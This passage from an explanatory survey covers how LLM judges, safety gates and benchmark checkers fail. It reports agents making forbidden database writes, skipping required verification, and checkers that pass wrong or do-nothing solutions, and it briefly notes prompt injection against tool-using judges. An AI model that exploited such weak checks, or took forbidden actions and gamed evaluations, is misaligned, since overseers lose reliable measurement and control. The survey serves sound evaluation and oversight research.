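Judges can also fail by keeping a verdict they should change. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. The judges classified material from three human-labelled datasets as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran each judge with five random seeds and varied the other material in the prompt.

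Worked examples made little difference. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the average F1 score was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with two to four correct ones and 0.69 with mislabelled ones. On Sorry-Bench, a public dataset of replies to unsafe requests, wrong labels lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.57, but most of that drop came from a few of the weaker judges.

New facts helped when the judge's training data could not have included them. One dataset had 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the judges' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average and by 0.19 for Cohere's Command-A, although Qwen3 did slightly worse. Similar explanations of regional terms did not consistently help on the multilingual prompts, probably because most of the judges had already learned the terms in training.

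Shuffling explanations between prompts did no significant harm, unlike supplying the wrong document on RAGTruth, because the judges had different tasks. A judge checking an answer against a source has to treat missing support as a fault, while one deciding whether a prompt is safe can ignore a note about unrelated slang.

Custom policies were harder for the judges to follow. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the researchers' standard safety policy, presumably because the policy resembled what the judges had learned in training. One altered version of the policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another classified even neutral mentions of a sensitive topic as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies called for changes to more than 15%.

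The judges seem to have understood the new rules better than these figures suggest. When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B", and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also made no errors when applying an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. The Claude models, however, misjudged 15% to 35% of items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but permitted by that policy.

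The researchers analysed only the verdicts, so the study can't show whether a judge's explanations would reveal that it had applied its own idea of safety instead of the policy. They tested few policies, and two of the three datasets came from their own company, Cohere. Still, anyone who writes a custom policy into a judge's prompt should check that verdicts change where the policy departs from common practice.

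They also found that judges that made more use of helpful context tended to be easier to mislead with irrelevant or wrong context. Controlling what the prompt contains is therefore more important with a judge that responds readily to it.

### Which verdict could this item legitimately change?

A practical test for each item in a judge's prompt is to ask which verdict it could change for a good reason. In the invented airline task, where a customer moves a booking to Friday for a $50 fee, the answers might be these:

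| Item in the judge's prompt | Verdicts it could legitimately change |
|---|---|
| The rule that a change costs $50 | Runs where the agent charged nothing or the wrong amount |
| The result of the agent's booking lookup | Runs where the agent misreported the booking |
| A reference database that shows a credit-card payment | Runs with the wrong flight or fee, but not runs that charged a gift card, which the policy also permits |
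| Another agent's opinion that the run was fine | None, unless the opinion points to evidence that the judge can check |
| A note that a low score will delay the product's launch | None |

The evaluator's designer can write down in advance which cases each added item should affect. Any item that should affect none of them should be removed from the prompt. The designer can then run the judge on the same cases with and without each remaining item. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the designer also needs to rerun the unchanged prompt to see how many.

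Verdict changes outside the expected cases suggest that the item is misleading the judge, as the reference summary did on FRANK. If verdicts stay the same inside the expected cases, the judge is probably not using the item. The test cases have to include some where the item makes a difference. For example, a judge that already assumes a $50 fee will give the same verdicts with and without the rule, so the designer has to change the fee to $75 to find out whether the judge reads the rule.

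## What transcripts and summaries leave out of an agent's run

A designer has to know what a judge's prompt contains before testing the items in it. That is easy to find out when the prompt holds a question, an article and an answer. But an agent's run can last dozens of turns, so the judge reads a written version of the run, which software has often already cut or condensed.

### How a run becomes a judge's input

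The record of a run goes through up to five steps on its way to the judge's prompt, and each step can lose evidence. In the airline task with the $50 fee, the losses might be these:

| Step | What happens | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The harness records messages, tool calls and tool results | Screenshots, and database changes that no tool result reports |
| Serialising | Code turns the records into one block of text | The system prompt with the $50 rule, if the code copies only the conversation |
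| Shortening | Code cuts whatever exceeds a length limit | The fare conditions at the end of a long booking record |
| Summarising | A program or a model condenses the rest | The customer's exact words when agreeing to the fee |
| Templating | Code pastes the text into the judge's prompt | Anything without a slot, such as the final state of the database |

The length limits can be tight. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave a judge only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If the transcript still exceeded 12,000 characters, code replaced the middle with a marker. Of the 120 transcripts Im studied most closely, 57 were longer than 12,000 characters before any cutting. The longest had 26,195, so the judge received less than half of it, although the prompt described it as the full transcript. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check on agents' database changes.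 Its step for reviewing suspected policy violations shows only the previous eight tool calls and cuts each result to 700 characters.

Even a complete transcript may contain no obvious sign of a violation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools check only that a request is well formed and that the record exists. If an agent asks such a tool to cancel a booking that the policy forbids cancelling, the tool cancels it and reports success. A judge can spot the violation only by comparing the call with the policy.

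### Four evaluators on the same 2,160 runs

A deployed service usually has no reference database to compare with, so it relies on a judge that reads transcripts. Im tested whether the judge is an adequate substitute. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model did each task three times under four conditions, one without safety gates and three with them, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im scored every run with four evaluators and classified them by the information they could use:

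| Evaluator | What it reads about the run | What it knows about the right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's checker | The final database and the agent's actions | The full reference: end state and required actions |
| Judge | The transcript, with tool calls | Only the simulated customer's script |
| Judge with policy | The same transcript | The customer's script and the policy document |
| Write rule | Whether the agent changed the database | Whether the task called for a change |

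The write rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, is a short program that fails a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or didn't change it when the task called for one. It doesn't check what the change was.

Im asked the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, for two verdicts on each run. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with the benchmark's checker on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the checker failed, and failed only 17 that the checker passed. These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all runs. Two evaluators that each passed 96% of runs at random would agree about 92% of the time, so the judge's consistency is weak evidence that it was reading carefully.

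To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the evaluators' verdicts or the reference answers. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it unchanged. They met to settle disagreements. Some kinds of run were over-represented in the sample, so Im weighted the results to estimate figures for all 2,160 runs.

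The judge matched the human label for task success on 58.4% of runs, compared with 56.8% for a rule that passed every run. Balanced accuracy, calculated from Im's weighted figures, is about 0.52 for the judge and about 0.82 for the benchmark's checker.

Eleven of the labelled runs contained a forbidden write, where the agent changed the database although it should have refused. In one of Im's examples, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it. The judge passed all 11 runs, with or without the policy. Im then removed the length limits, in case they had hidden the evidence, and added two stronger judges:

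| Evaluator (judges read full transcripts) | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
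| The benchmark's checker | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The two GPT-4.1 models passed nearly every forbidden write, even though the forbidden call was in the transcript and the policy was in the prompt. The transcript may not have shown whether a booking qualified for cancellation, because the agent may never have checked. But a careful reader with the policy would notice that nobody had established whether it qualified.

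The customer's script may have made the judges more lenient. Customers in these tasks often want something the policy forbids, and a judge that reads the script might count the run as a success if the customer gets it. Im did not test this.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, did use the policy, since its verdicts changed sharply when it received the document. It caught every forbidden write but became too strict, marking as failures 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct. The weaker judges remained too lenient even with the policy.

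The write rule was certain to catch all 11 forbidden writes because of how Im defined them. A run counted as a forbidden write if the annotators judged the database decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the rule tests for that second condition. A fairer test is the full set of 53 runs where the annotators judged the database decision wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, the benchmark's checker 40, and Sol without the policy 34. The GPT-4.1 mini judges caught 6 to 9. In 25 of the 29 runs the rule missed, the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

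The rule also used the reference answer to determine whether the task called for a change, information that none of the judges received. Im did not run a judge with that information, so the comparison does not separate its value from the value of using a program. Im suggests that a deployed service could specify, for each type of request, whether it should change data. That would work for a question about opening hours, but whether a cancellation should go through depends on the booking.

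Eleven forbidden writes is a small number, both annotators worked at the same company, and every judge came from OpenAI. The annotators also had low agreement on policy compliance, even after revising their criteria (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31). None of the evaluators judged compliance better than a rule that called every run compliant. The reference answers may also be unreliable, since *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks whose policy allows more than one reading. The human labels partly protect the main result from this problem, because the annotators did not see the reference answers.

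### Safety gates that read a digest

Removing the length limits barely changed the judge's verdicts, but shortened evidence caused serious problems elsewhere in the same study. Three of the four conditions used safety gates, which check a database change before it takes effect. In the mildest of these, GPT-4.1 mini compared each proposed change with the policy and recorded any objection, but the change went ahead either way. In the next, the agent had up to two chances to revise the change, after which its last draft went through. In the strictest, the gate blocked a draft that still failed and ended the run.

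The model that verified the changes read a digest of the conversation. The digest contained the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If it exceeded 6,000 characters, the program kept only the last eight messages. Twenty messages reach that limit at an average of 300 characters each, so a few long tool results can remove the start of a conversation from the digest.

Im traced the consequences in two retail runs under the strictest gate. In one, the agent proposed a legitimate change to an order, and the verifier rejected it five times. From the second rejection on, the verifier objected that nothing in the conversation confirmed the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, so the digest had cut it off. The gate blocked the change and ended the run.

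In the other run, five long tool results took the digest over its limit, and the program dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier rejected a valid cancellation and return three times, and the agent gave up. The judge passed both runs, although the benchmark's checker had failed them.

Without gates, forbidden writes occurred in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs, and the gates did not reduce them significantly. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, 17 runs that passed the write rule without gates failed it under the strictest gate, and only 4 went from failing to passing. After Im corrected for running eight tests, this difference was not significant either.

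The digest could explain why retail did worse, because 59% of retail tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline ones. But Im confirmed the fault in only two runs and did not repair the gate and rerun it, so how much of the harm the fault caused is unknown. Im also found the same kind of cut in the human annotators' packets and fixed it before they began labelling.

The judge and the gate probably handled missing evidence differently because they had different defaults. The judge passed a run unless something looked wrong, so cutting the transcript gave it no new reason to fail the run. The gate required proof of each precondition, so losing one line was enough for it to reject the run. The same truncation can therefore cause false passes in a lenient evaluator and false failures in a strict one.

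*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports better results from a different kind of gate, which applied fixed rules in the τ²-bench airline domain. The gate blocked 33 calls in 24 of 100 runs and raised the pass rate by 15 percentage points (interval 4 to 26). It blocked none of the 49 database changes in the tasks' reference solutions. Im used a different simulated customer, so the two results are not directly comparable.

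### Correct final states that hide skipped checks

The benchmark's checker did best in Im's study, but it can miss an agent's failure to verify what a customer says. Suppose a customer says they booked a flight this morning and asks to cancel it under a rule that allows cancellation within 24 hours. One agent looks up the booking date. Another takes the customer's word for it, so it would also cancel the flight of a customer who lied. If the customer is telling the truth, both runs end with the same database, and a checker that reads only the final state cannot tell them apart.

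Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for runs like the second one in the transcripts of six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. ToolGuard, an earlier system from the same group, turns the policy into code that checks each type of database change.
2. For each change in a transcript, a program runs the matching code until it requests a fact, such as the booking date.
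3. The program searches the agent's earlier tool results for that fact, from the same lookup or an equivalent one.
4. If the fact is missing and the run still ended in the correct state, the run is a near-miss.

Near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed the database. Those runs include failed ones, so the share among passing runs must be higher. Qwen2.5-72b, for example, had a reported rate of 8.4%, with about 12 near-misses. It passed only about 78 runs in all, so near-misses made up at least 15% of its passing runs with a database change. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead counted individual database changes in passing runs. For its baseline agent, 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked at least one required lookup.

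These rates depend on the code that searches the transcripts. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1 Codex found every near-miss but also raised many false alarms. Using it would have raised one agent's rate over all its runs from 7% to 17%.

Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status, for which the researchers had added a dedicated tool to the benchmark. Agents could get the same information from a flight search, so the omission still counts, but the rates may not carry over to the unmodified benchmark.

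Some of the 40 correct runs that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as failures when it had the policy may have been near-misses. Im's annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation and to forgive mistakes that the agent had corrected, so a judge that objected to a skipped check would be wrong by their standard. Someone would have to read Sol's explanations for those runs to find out how many of its objections were of this kind.

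An evaluator that checks whether an agent followed procedure needs both the record of the run and the rules that applied to it. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that takes the rules from the agent's prompt and system instructions and checks the transcript against them.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

The judge can also make up for an incomplete transcript by looking things up, as in the systems that You and colleagues survey. In the airline task, such a judge could query the final database to see whether the Friday booking exists. On other tasks, it might open a file that the agent claims to have saved, or load a web page. The judge chooses a check, reads the result, adds it to its notes, and either continues or gives a verdict.

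The systems in the survey differ in how much freedom the judge has. Some follow a fixed rule, such as sending every coding answer to a program that runs it. Others search only when the evidence seems insufficient, or use each result to choose the next check. A few create new evidence by testing the agent's software or operating its interface.

A judge that can query the environment can find evidence missing from the transcript, but this helps less if the judge ignores evidence it already has. The GPT-4.1 judges in Im's study might well have queried the database, confirmed that the forbidden cancellation had gone through, and passed the run anyway. The judge still needs the transcript, because the final database would not reveal a near-miss. The environment must also stay as the agent left it until the judge inspects it, which is difficult to ensure with a live web page.

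Measured gains are uneven. A comparison by You et al. covered five evidence-gathering judges and three conventional reasoning models trained to compare responses. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 83.7%, the other four scored 50% to 67%, and the conventional models scored 70% to 74%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best judge of each type scored about the same (66.7% and 67.7%). The comparison is rough because the judges were built on different underlying models. It is also weak evidence of how well they judge agents, because each test item is a fixed pair of responses with no database or files to inspect.

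Each extra action a judge takes can also go wrong. You et al. list failures in which a judge checks the wrong claim, retrieves weak evidence, misreads a tool's result or carries an early mistake forward in memory. The verdict may still look well supported because it comes with a record of checks.

*Veritas* (2026) describes a case from a τ²-bench airline task in which a coding agent had to write a program to verify the outcome. The agent had the task, the tools and the initial database, but not the policy. It saw that the stored basic-economy bookings had no bags and concluded that these passengers get no free bags. But the bookings recorded only what travellers had chosen, and the policy gives silver members one free bag per basic-economy passenger. A second version of the agent could search a library of rules from other tasks. It found a related rule about silver members, then searched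 the machine for the policy, which was not there.

Access to tools also makes the judge a security risk. Text it retrieves may contain instructions aimed at it (prompt injection), and a careless query could change the database it is supposed to inspect. You et al. recommend limits on the judge's actions, explicit rules for when it should stop, and a way to pass difficult cases to a person.

Each check also takes time and money, and the delays add up when one check depends on the result of another. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for product teams, recommends a search tool only for transcripts too long to give the judge directly. Otherwise, it advises giving each judge only the parts relevant to the failure it checks for.

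## Checkers that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

A checker returns the same verdict on the same input, and an agent's confident last message can't change the verdict. The checker in Im's study did better than any of the judges but still made mistakes. A checker applies only the rule its author wrote, so it produces false fails when that rule is stricter than the task and false passes when it is looser.

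### How correct work fails

Exact-match rules cause the simplest false failures. Truong (2025), summarizing *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that expects "4" and marks "4.00" wrong. Agents run into the same problem with longer answers. In one task from WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on websites, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book. Dong and colleagues report that the benchmark failed the agent even though it correctly listed all five posts.

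A test can also demand a detail that the task never mentions. SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model receives a report or request along with the project's code, and its solution must pass hidden tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which users of the tool pylint wanted its diagrams to show Python type hints. The project's fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If a solution shows the type hints but gives its function another name, the import fails before any test of the solution's behaviour can run.

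Another task describes one bug in a function from the mathematics library SymPy. The project fixed three bugs in that function at once, so the tests cover all three. Models often fix the described bug but fail the tests for the other two.

Reference answers can be wrong from the start. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, whose instruction names one heart-recording file while the reference solution reads another. If an agent follows the instruction, the checker compares its output with results from a different file. Reference answers can also become outdated. If a task asks for a museum's ticket price and the museum later raises it, an agent that reports the current price fails.

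A broken environment can make a task impossible regardless of the checker. In AssistantBench, agents have to find information on the open web. In one run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block programs) from Google. The benchmark recorded a failure, though the run is very weak evidence about the agent's ability to search.

### How wrong work passes

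Thin tests check too little of what the task requires. *Veritas* describes a task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, in which the agent must process transaction records and assign each one to a customer. The checker compares only five totals and doesn't check the customer assignments, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. This is another example of the limit on observability, since a correct database and a useless one can have the same five totals.

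Another checker in that benchmark looks for five text patterns in the agent's script for analysing patient survival. A single line of code that never runs can contain all five, so the checker passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

Some checks pass an agent that does nothing. In 24 of the 146 airline and banking tasks that *Veritas* tested from τ²-bench, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. In 23 of those, the checker tests only whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that never replies to the customer gets full marks. An agent that makes a change it should have refused still fails, but one that stays silent scores the same as one that correctly refuses.

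### How often computer-use agents fail unfairly

Dong and colleagues estimated how often a failing score is wrong. They took 150 published runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop work had scored as failures. Reviewers classified each run as a real failure, correct work that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or too unclear to call.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed and 30 on which they had agreed. The final labels for those 104 runs came from the people, by majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

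Of the failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The checker had rejected correct work in 10.7% of the failed runs, and the task was broken in another 4.7%.

| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Runs | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | The answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
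| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual content | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a business platform | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | The answer, against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by fault rate. Even WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate above 10%. The types of fault are more informative. WebArena's string matching rejected valid answers, OSWorld's checks missed valid ways to finish a task, and AssistantBench depended on websites that had changed or blocked the agent.

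The labels are uncertain too. Among the 104 runs that all four annotators labelled, the share they judged wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. That set was harder than the full sample because it included every run on which the models disagreed.

Reviewers also needed screenshots to catch some of the checkers' mistakes. When the researchers removed them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14. Claude changed 13 verdicts and detected 6 instead of 10. A text-only audit would therefore have made the checkers look better than they are.

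Every run in the sample had failed, so the audit could not estimate false passes and can't be used to correct a score. For example, if an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures are correct work, its true success rate is about 46% only if none of its passes are false.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

The share of a system's failures that are the checker's fault also depends on how good the system is. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject every solution. If a system passes 40% of the tasks, the faulty ones account for a sixth of its failures (10% out of 60%). If it passes 80%, they account for half (10% out of 20%). An audit of only the tasks that strong models still fail will therefore find a high fault rate even if most of the benchmark is sound.

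OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems it had selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

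The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 problems, so the true share may be higher. The tests for those 362 are less likely to reject correct solutions, because o3 solved the problems consistently, but they may miss wrong ones. *Veritas* cites an earlier study that found that the tests for 26 of the 500 problems accepted wrong solutions.

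OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks then ran in parallel:

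- Software agents inspected the code, ran tests and examined how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are faulty. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the estimate excludes any faults in them. The engineers may also have been more likely to judge a task faulty because they saw only suspect tasks.

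Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models had passed 80.3% of the same 731 tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, 65.9% are sound, so at least 14.4 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of these passes were probably wrong fixes that thin tests accepted. The engineers chose thin tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the models passed all of those tasks, at least 5 points came from tasks with other main faults, where a model must have guessed the missing details or remembered the original fix from training.

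The effect of the faults on a score is therefore hard to predict. Removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score, depending on which of them the model passed.

### Wrong solutions that official checkers accept

To look for false passes, an auditor can submit work that is known to be wrong and see whether the checker accepts it. *Veritas* did this for several benchmarks, starting from each task's reference solution:

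1. Run the reference solution and confirm that the checker passes it.
2. Submit a run that does nothing, which should normally fail.
3. Damage the reference solution slightly, for example by leaving out a step, changing one value or corrupting an output file.
4. Where possible, add something harmless, such as an extra database lookup, and confirm that the checker still passes the result.
5. Have a person examine each unexpected verdict to decide whether the checker or the test solution is at fault.

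For Agents' Last Exam, the researchers had a language model read each checker's source code and report suspected faults. A second model saw each report and the code and tried to refute the claim. Of the first model's 723 reports, 158 survived. The researchers could test 70 of these by running a solution designed to expose the fault. The tests confirmed 36 reports and contradicted 2, and one test failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

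The confirmed faults across six benchmarks were these:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Faults confirmed by running solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 tasks accept a run with a missing or altered step; on 24 others the database comparison passes a run that does nothing |
| DeepSWE, a coding benchmark | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
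| MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use | 500 | On 72 tasks the verdict changes when the input doesn't; on 47 a correct paraphrase fails |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a faulty output |
| TB-Science 0.1, scientific command-line work | 70 | 3 tasks accept a faulty output |

The last two rows understate the fault rates. The reference solution worked in the researchers' set-up on only 33 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the TB-Science tasks, so the rates were 6 of 33 for Terminal-Bench and 3 of 39 for TB-Science. On the 33 τ²-bench tasks where the checker accepted some altered runs, it caught an average of 53% of the alterations.

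MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed answers that were 6% off.

*Veritas* concludes that official checkers are more often too lenient than too strict. The best evidence comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the auditing model could report either kind of fault. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 described a checker as too lenient and 29 described one as too strict, although the researchers had confirmed only a minority of them by execution.

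On the other benchmarks, the results depended partly on which solutions were tested. An incomplete DeepSWE solution can expose a false pass but never a false fail. The harmless variants on τ²-bench only added to the reference solution, so they would not show whether a checker rejects a different valid route to the same goal. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not find false passes.

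OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro looked for checkers that reject right answers and for ones that accept wrong answers. The engineers considered 34.1% of the benchmark broken, including 9.4% where the main fault was thin tests, which can accept wrong answers. Most of the remaining faults would tend to reject right answers. Accepting wrong answers may therefore be the more common fault in Agents' Last Exam, and rejecting right ones the more common fault in SWE-bench Pro, but there is no good estimate for benchmarks in general.

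The main purpose of *Veritas* was to have language models write new checkers from the task alone, without a reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, these checkers rejected 97% of the runs that did nothing and 89% of the cut or corrupted solutions that the official tests also rejected. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

Adding checks can make a checker reject more correct runs. The model had nine rules for writing checkers, including one to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Without these rules, it wrote more checks for τ²-bench, and its checkers rejected more correct runs. Agreement with the official verdicts (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.787 to 0.250.

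### Finding faulty questions from patterns in the scores

Running test solutions requires a working environment for every task, and checking every question by hand is slow. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The full *Fantastic Bugs* paper, by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), instead looks for suspicious patterns in existing results.

Suppose several models have answered N questions. Let X_j be 1 if a model gets question j right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let S be the model's total score. The method assumes that S contains all the information in the answers about the model's ability, so once S is known, it shouldn't matter which questions the model got right.

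If answers are also independent of each other for models of the same ability, this assumption leads to the Rasch model, a standard model from educational testing:

P(X_j = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z_j))

Here θ is the model's ability and z_j is the question's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated. Truong and colleagues use three statistics to find questions that break this pattern.

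**Item-total correlation** compares results on a question with total scores:

r_j = Cov(X_j, S) / (σ_Xj × σ_S)

**Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the question with each of the others and takes the mean:

T_j = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σₖ≠ⱼ ρ_jk

The tetrachoric correlation ρ_jk treats a right or wrong result on each of questions j and k as the product of a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale, and estimates the correlation between the two scales. It is negative when ad is smaller than bc, where a is the share of models that get both questions right, b the share that get only j right, c the share that get only k right, and d the share that get both wrong.

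**The scalability score** adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce:

Z_j = √(N − 1) × Σₖ≠ⱼ Cov(X_j, Xₖ) / √[Σₖ≠ⱼ Var(X_j) × Var(Xₖ)]

The factor √(N − 1) is the same for every question, so it affects neither the sign nor the order.

Suppose six models have total scores of 90, 85, 80, 60, 50 and 40, and the stored answer to one question is wrong. The three strongest models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while the three weakest give the stored answer and are marked right. The item-total correlation for this question is about −0.94. Suppose also that only the three strongest models get a second, sound question right. No model is then marked right on both questions or wrong on both, so a and d are zero and the tetrachoric correlation between the questions is also negative.

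The researchers tested the method on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of these questions invalid. For the same number of questions inspected, the three statistics found more of the invalid ones than two simpler measures of disagreement between models did. The three statistics found many invalid questions quickly, but the rate then dropped, and no single statistic found them all.

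Across nine benchmarks, the best result was that experts confirmed faults in 84% of the questions the method flagged. The computation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, so even a much lower rate would save reviewers a good deal of time.

These statistics can't detect every kind of fault. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary and the correlations are undefined. This could happen because a coding task's tests reject all correct solutions, or because the task is sound but very hard. Likewise, if a test checks too little and passes every model, the scores show no sign of the fault.

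A sound question can also have negative correlations if the benchmark measures several skills. In a test that combines mathematics with knowledge of Thai, the models best at Thai might be worse at mathematics, so a Thai question could correlate negatively with the rest of the test. Truong and colleagues show that this can't happen when the skills are positively correlated across models and no question favours models with less of a skill. Because sound questions can be flagged when those conditions don't hold, they treat a flag as a reason for an expert to look at the question.

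### Language models as auditors

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which uses a language model to find and report contradictions between the parts of a task. The model receives the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment configuration in one prompt. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction requires molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a chemical structure as a string of characters. The evaluation script checks for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

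Each of these parts can look fine on its own, which may be why several rounds of human review missed the problem. BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. Experts had separately addressed 24 faults in a set of 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Five models running BenchGuard together identified 83.3% of these faults for less than $15 in total.

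*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, runs an agent that can open files and execute commands. The tool classifies each fault as a problem with the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, and rates its severity. It can work from the task files alone or also read records of earlier runs.

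The tool audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, using only the task files, and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most tasks need only a number as the answer, and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where many evaluations rely on judges and rubrics.

These are counts of what the tool reported, so they depend on how often it is right. Wang and colleagues had people review samples of its findings. They also compared both tools with the expert revisions to BIXBench, using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to run each tool:

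| Findings | Compared with | Number | Full match | At least partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit, major faults in 12 benchmarks | Human review | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, minor faults in the same 12 | Human review | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit with run records, major faults in SWE-bench Verified | Human review | 25 | 92% | 96% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit on BIXBench | Expert revisions | 28 | 50.0% | 71.4% |
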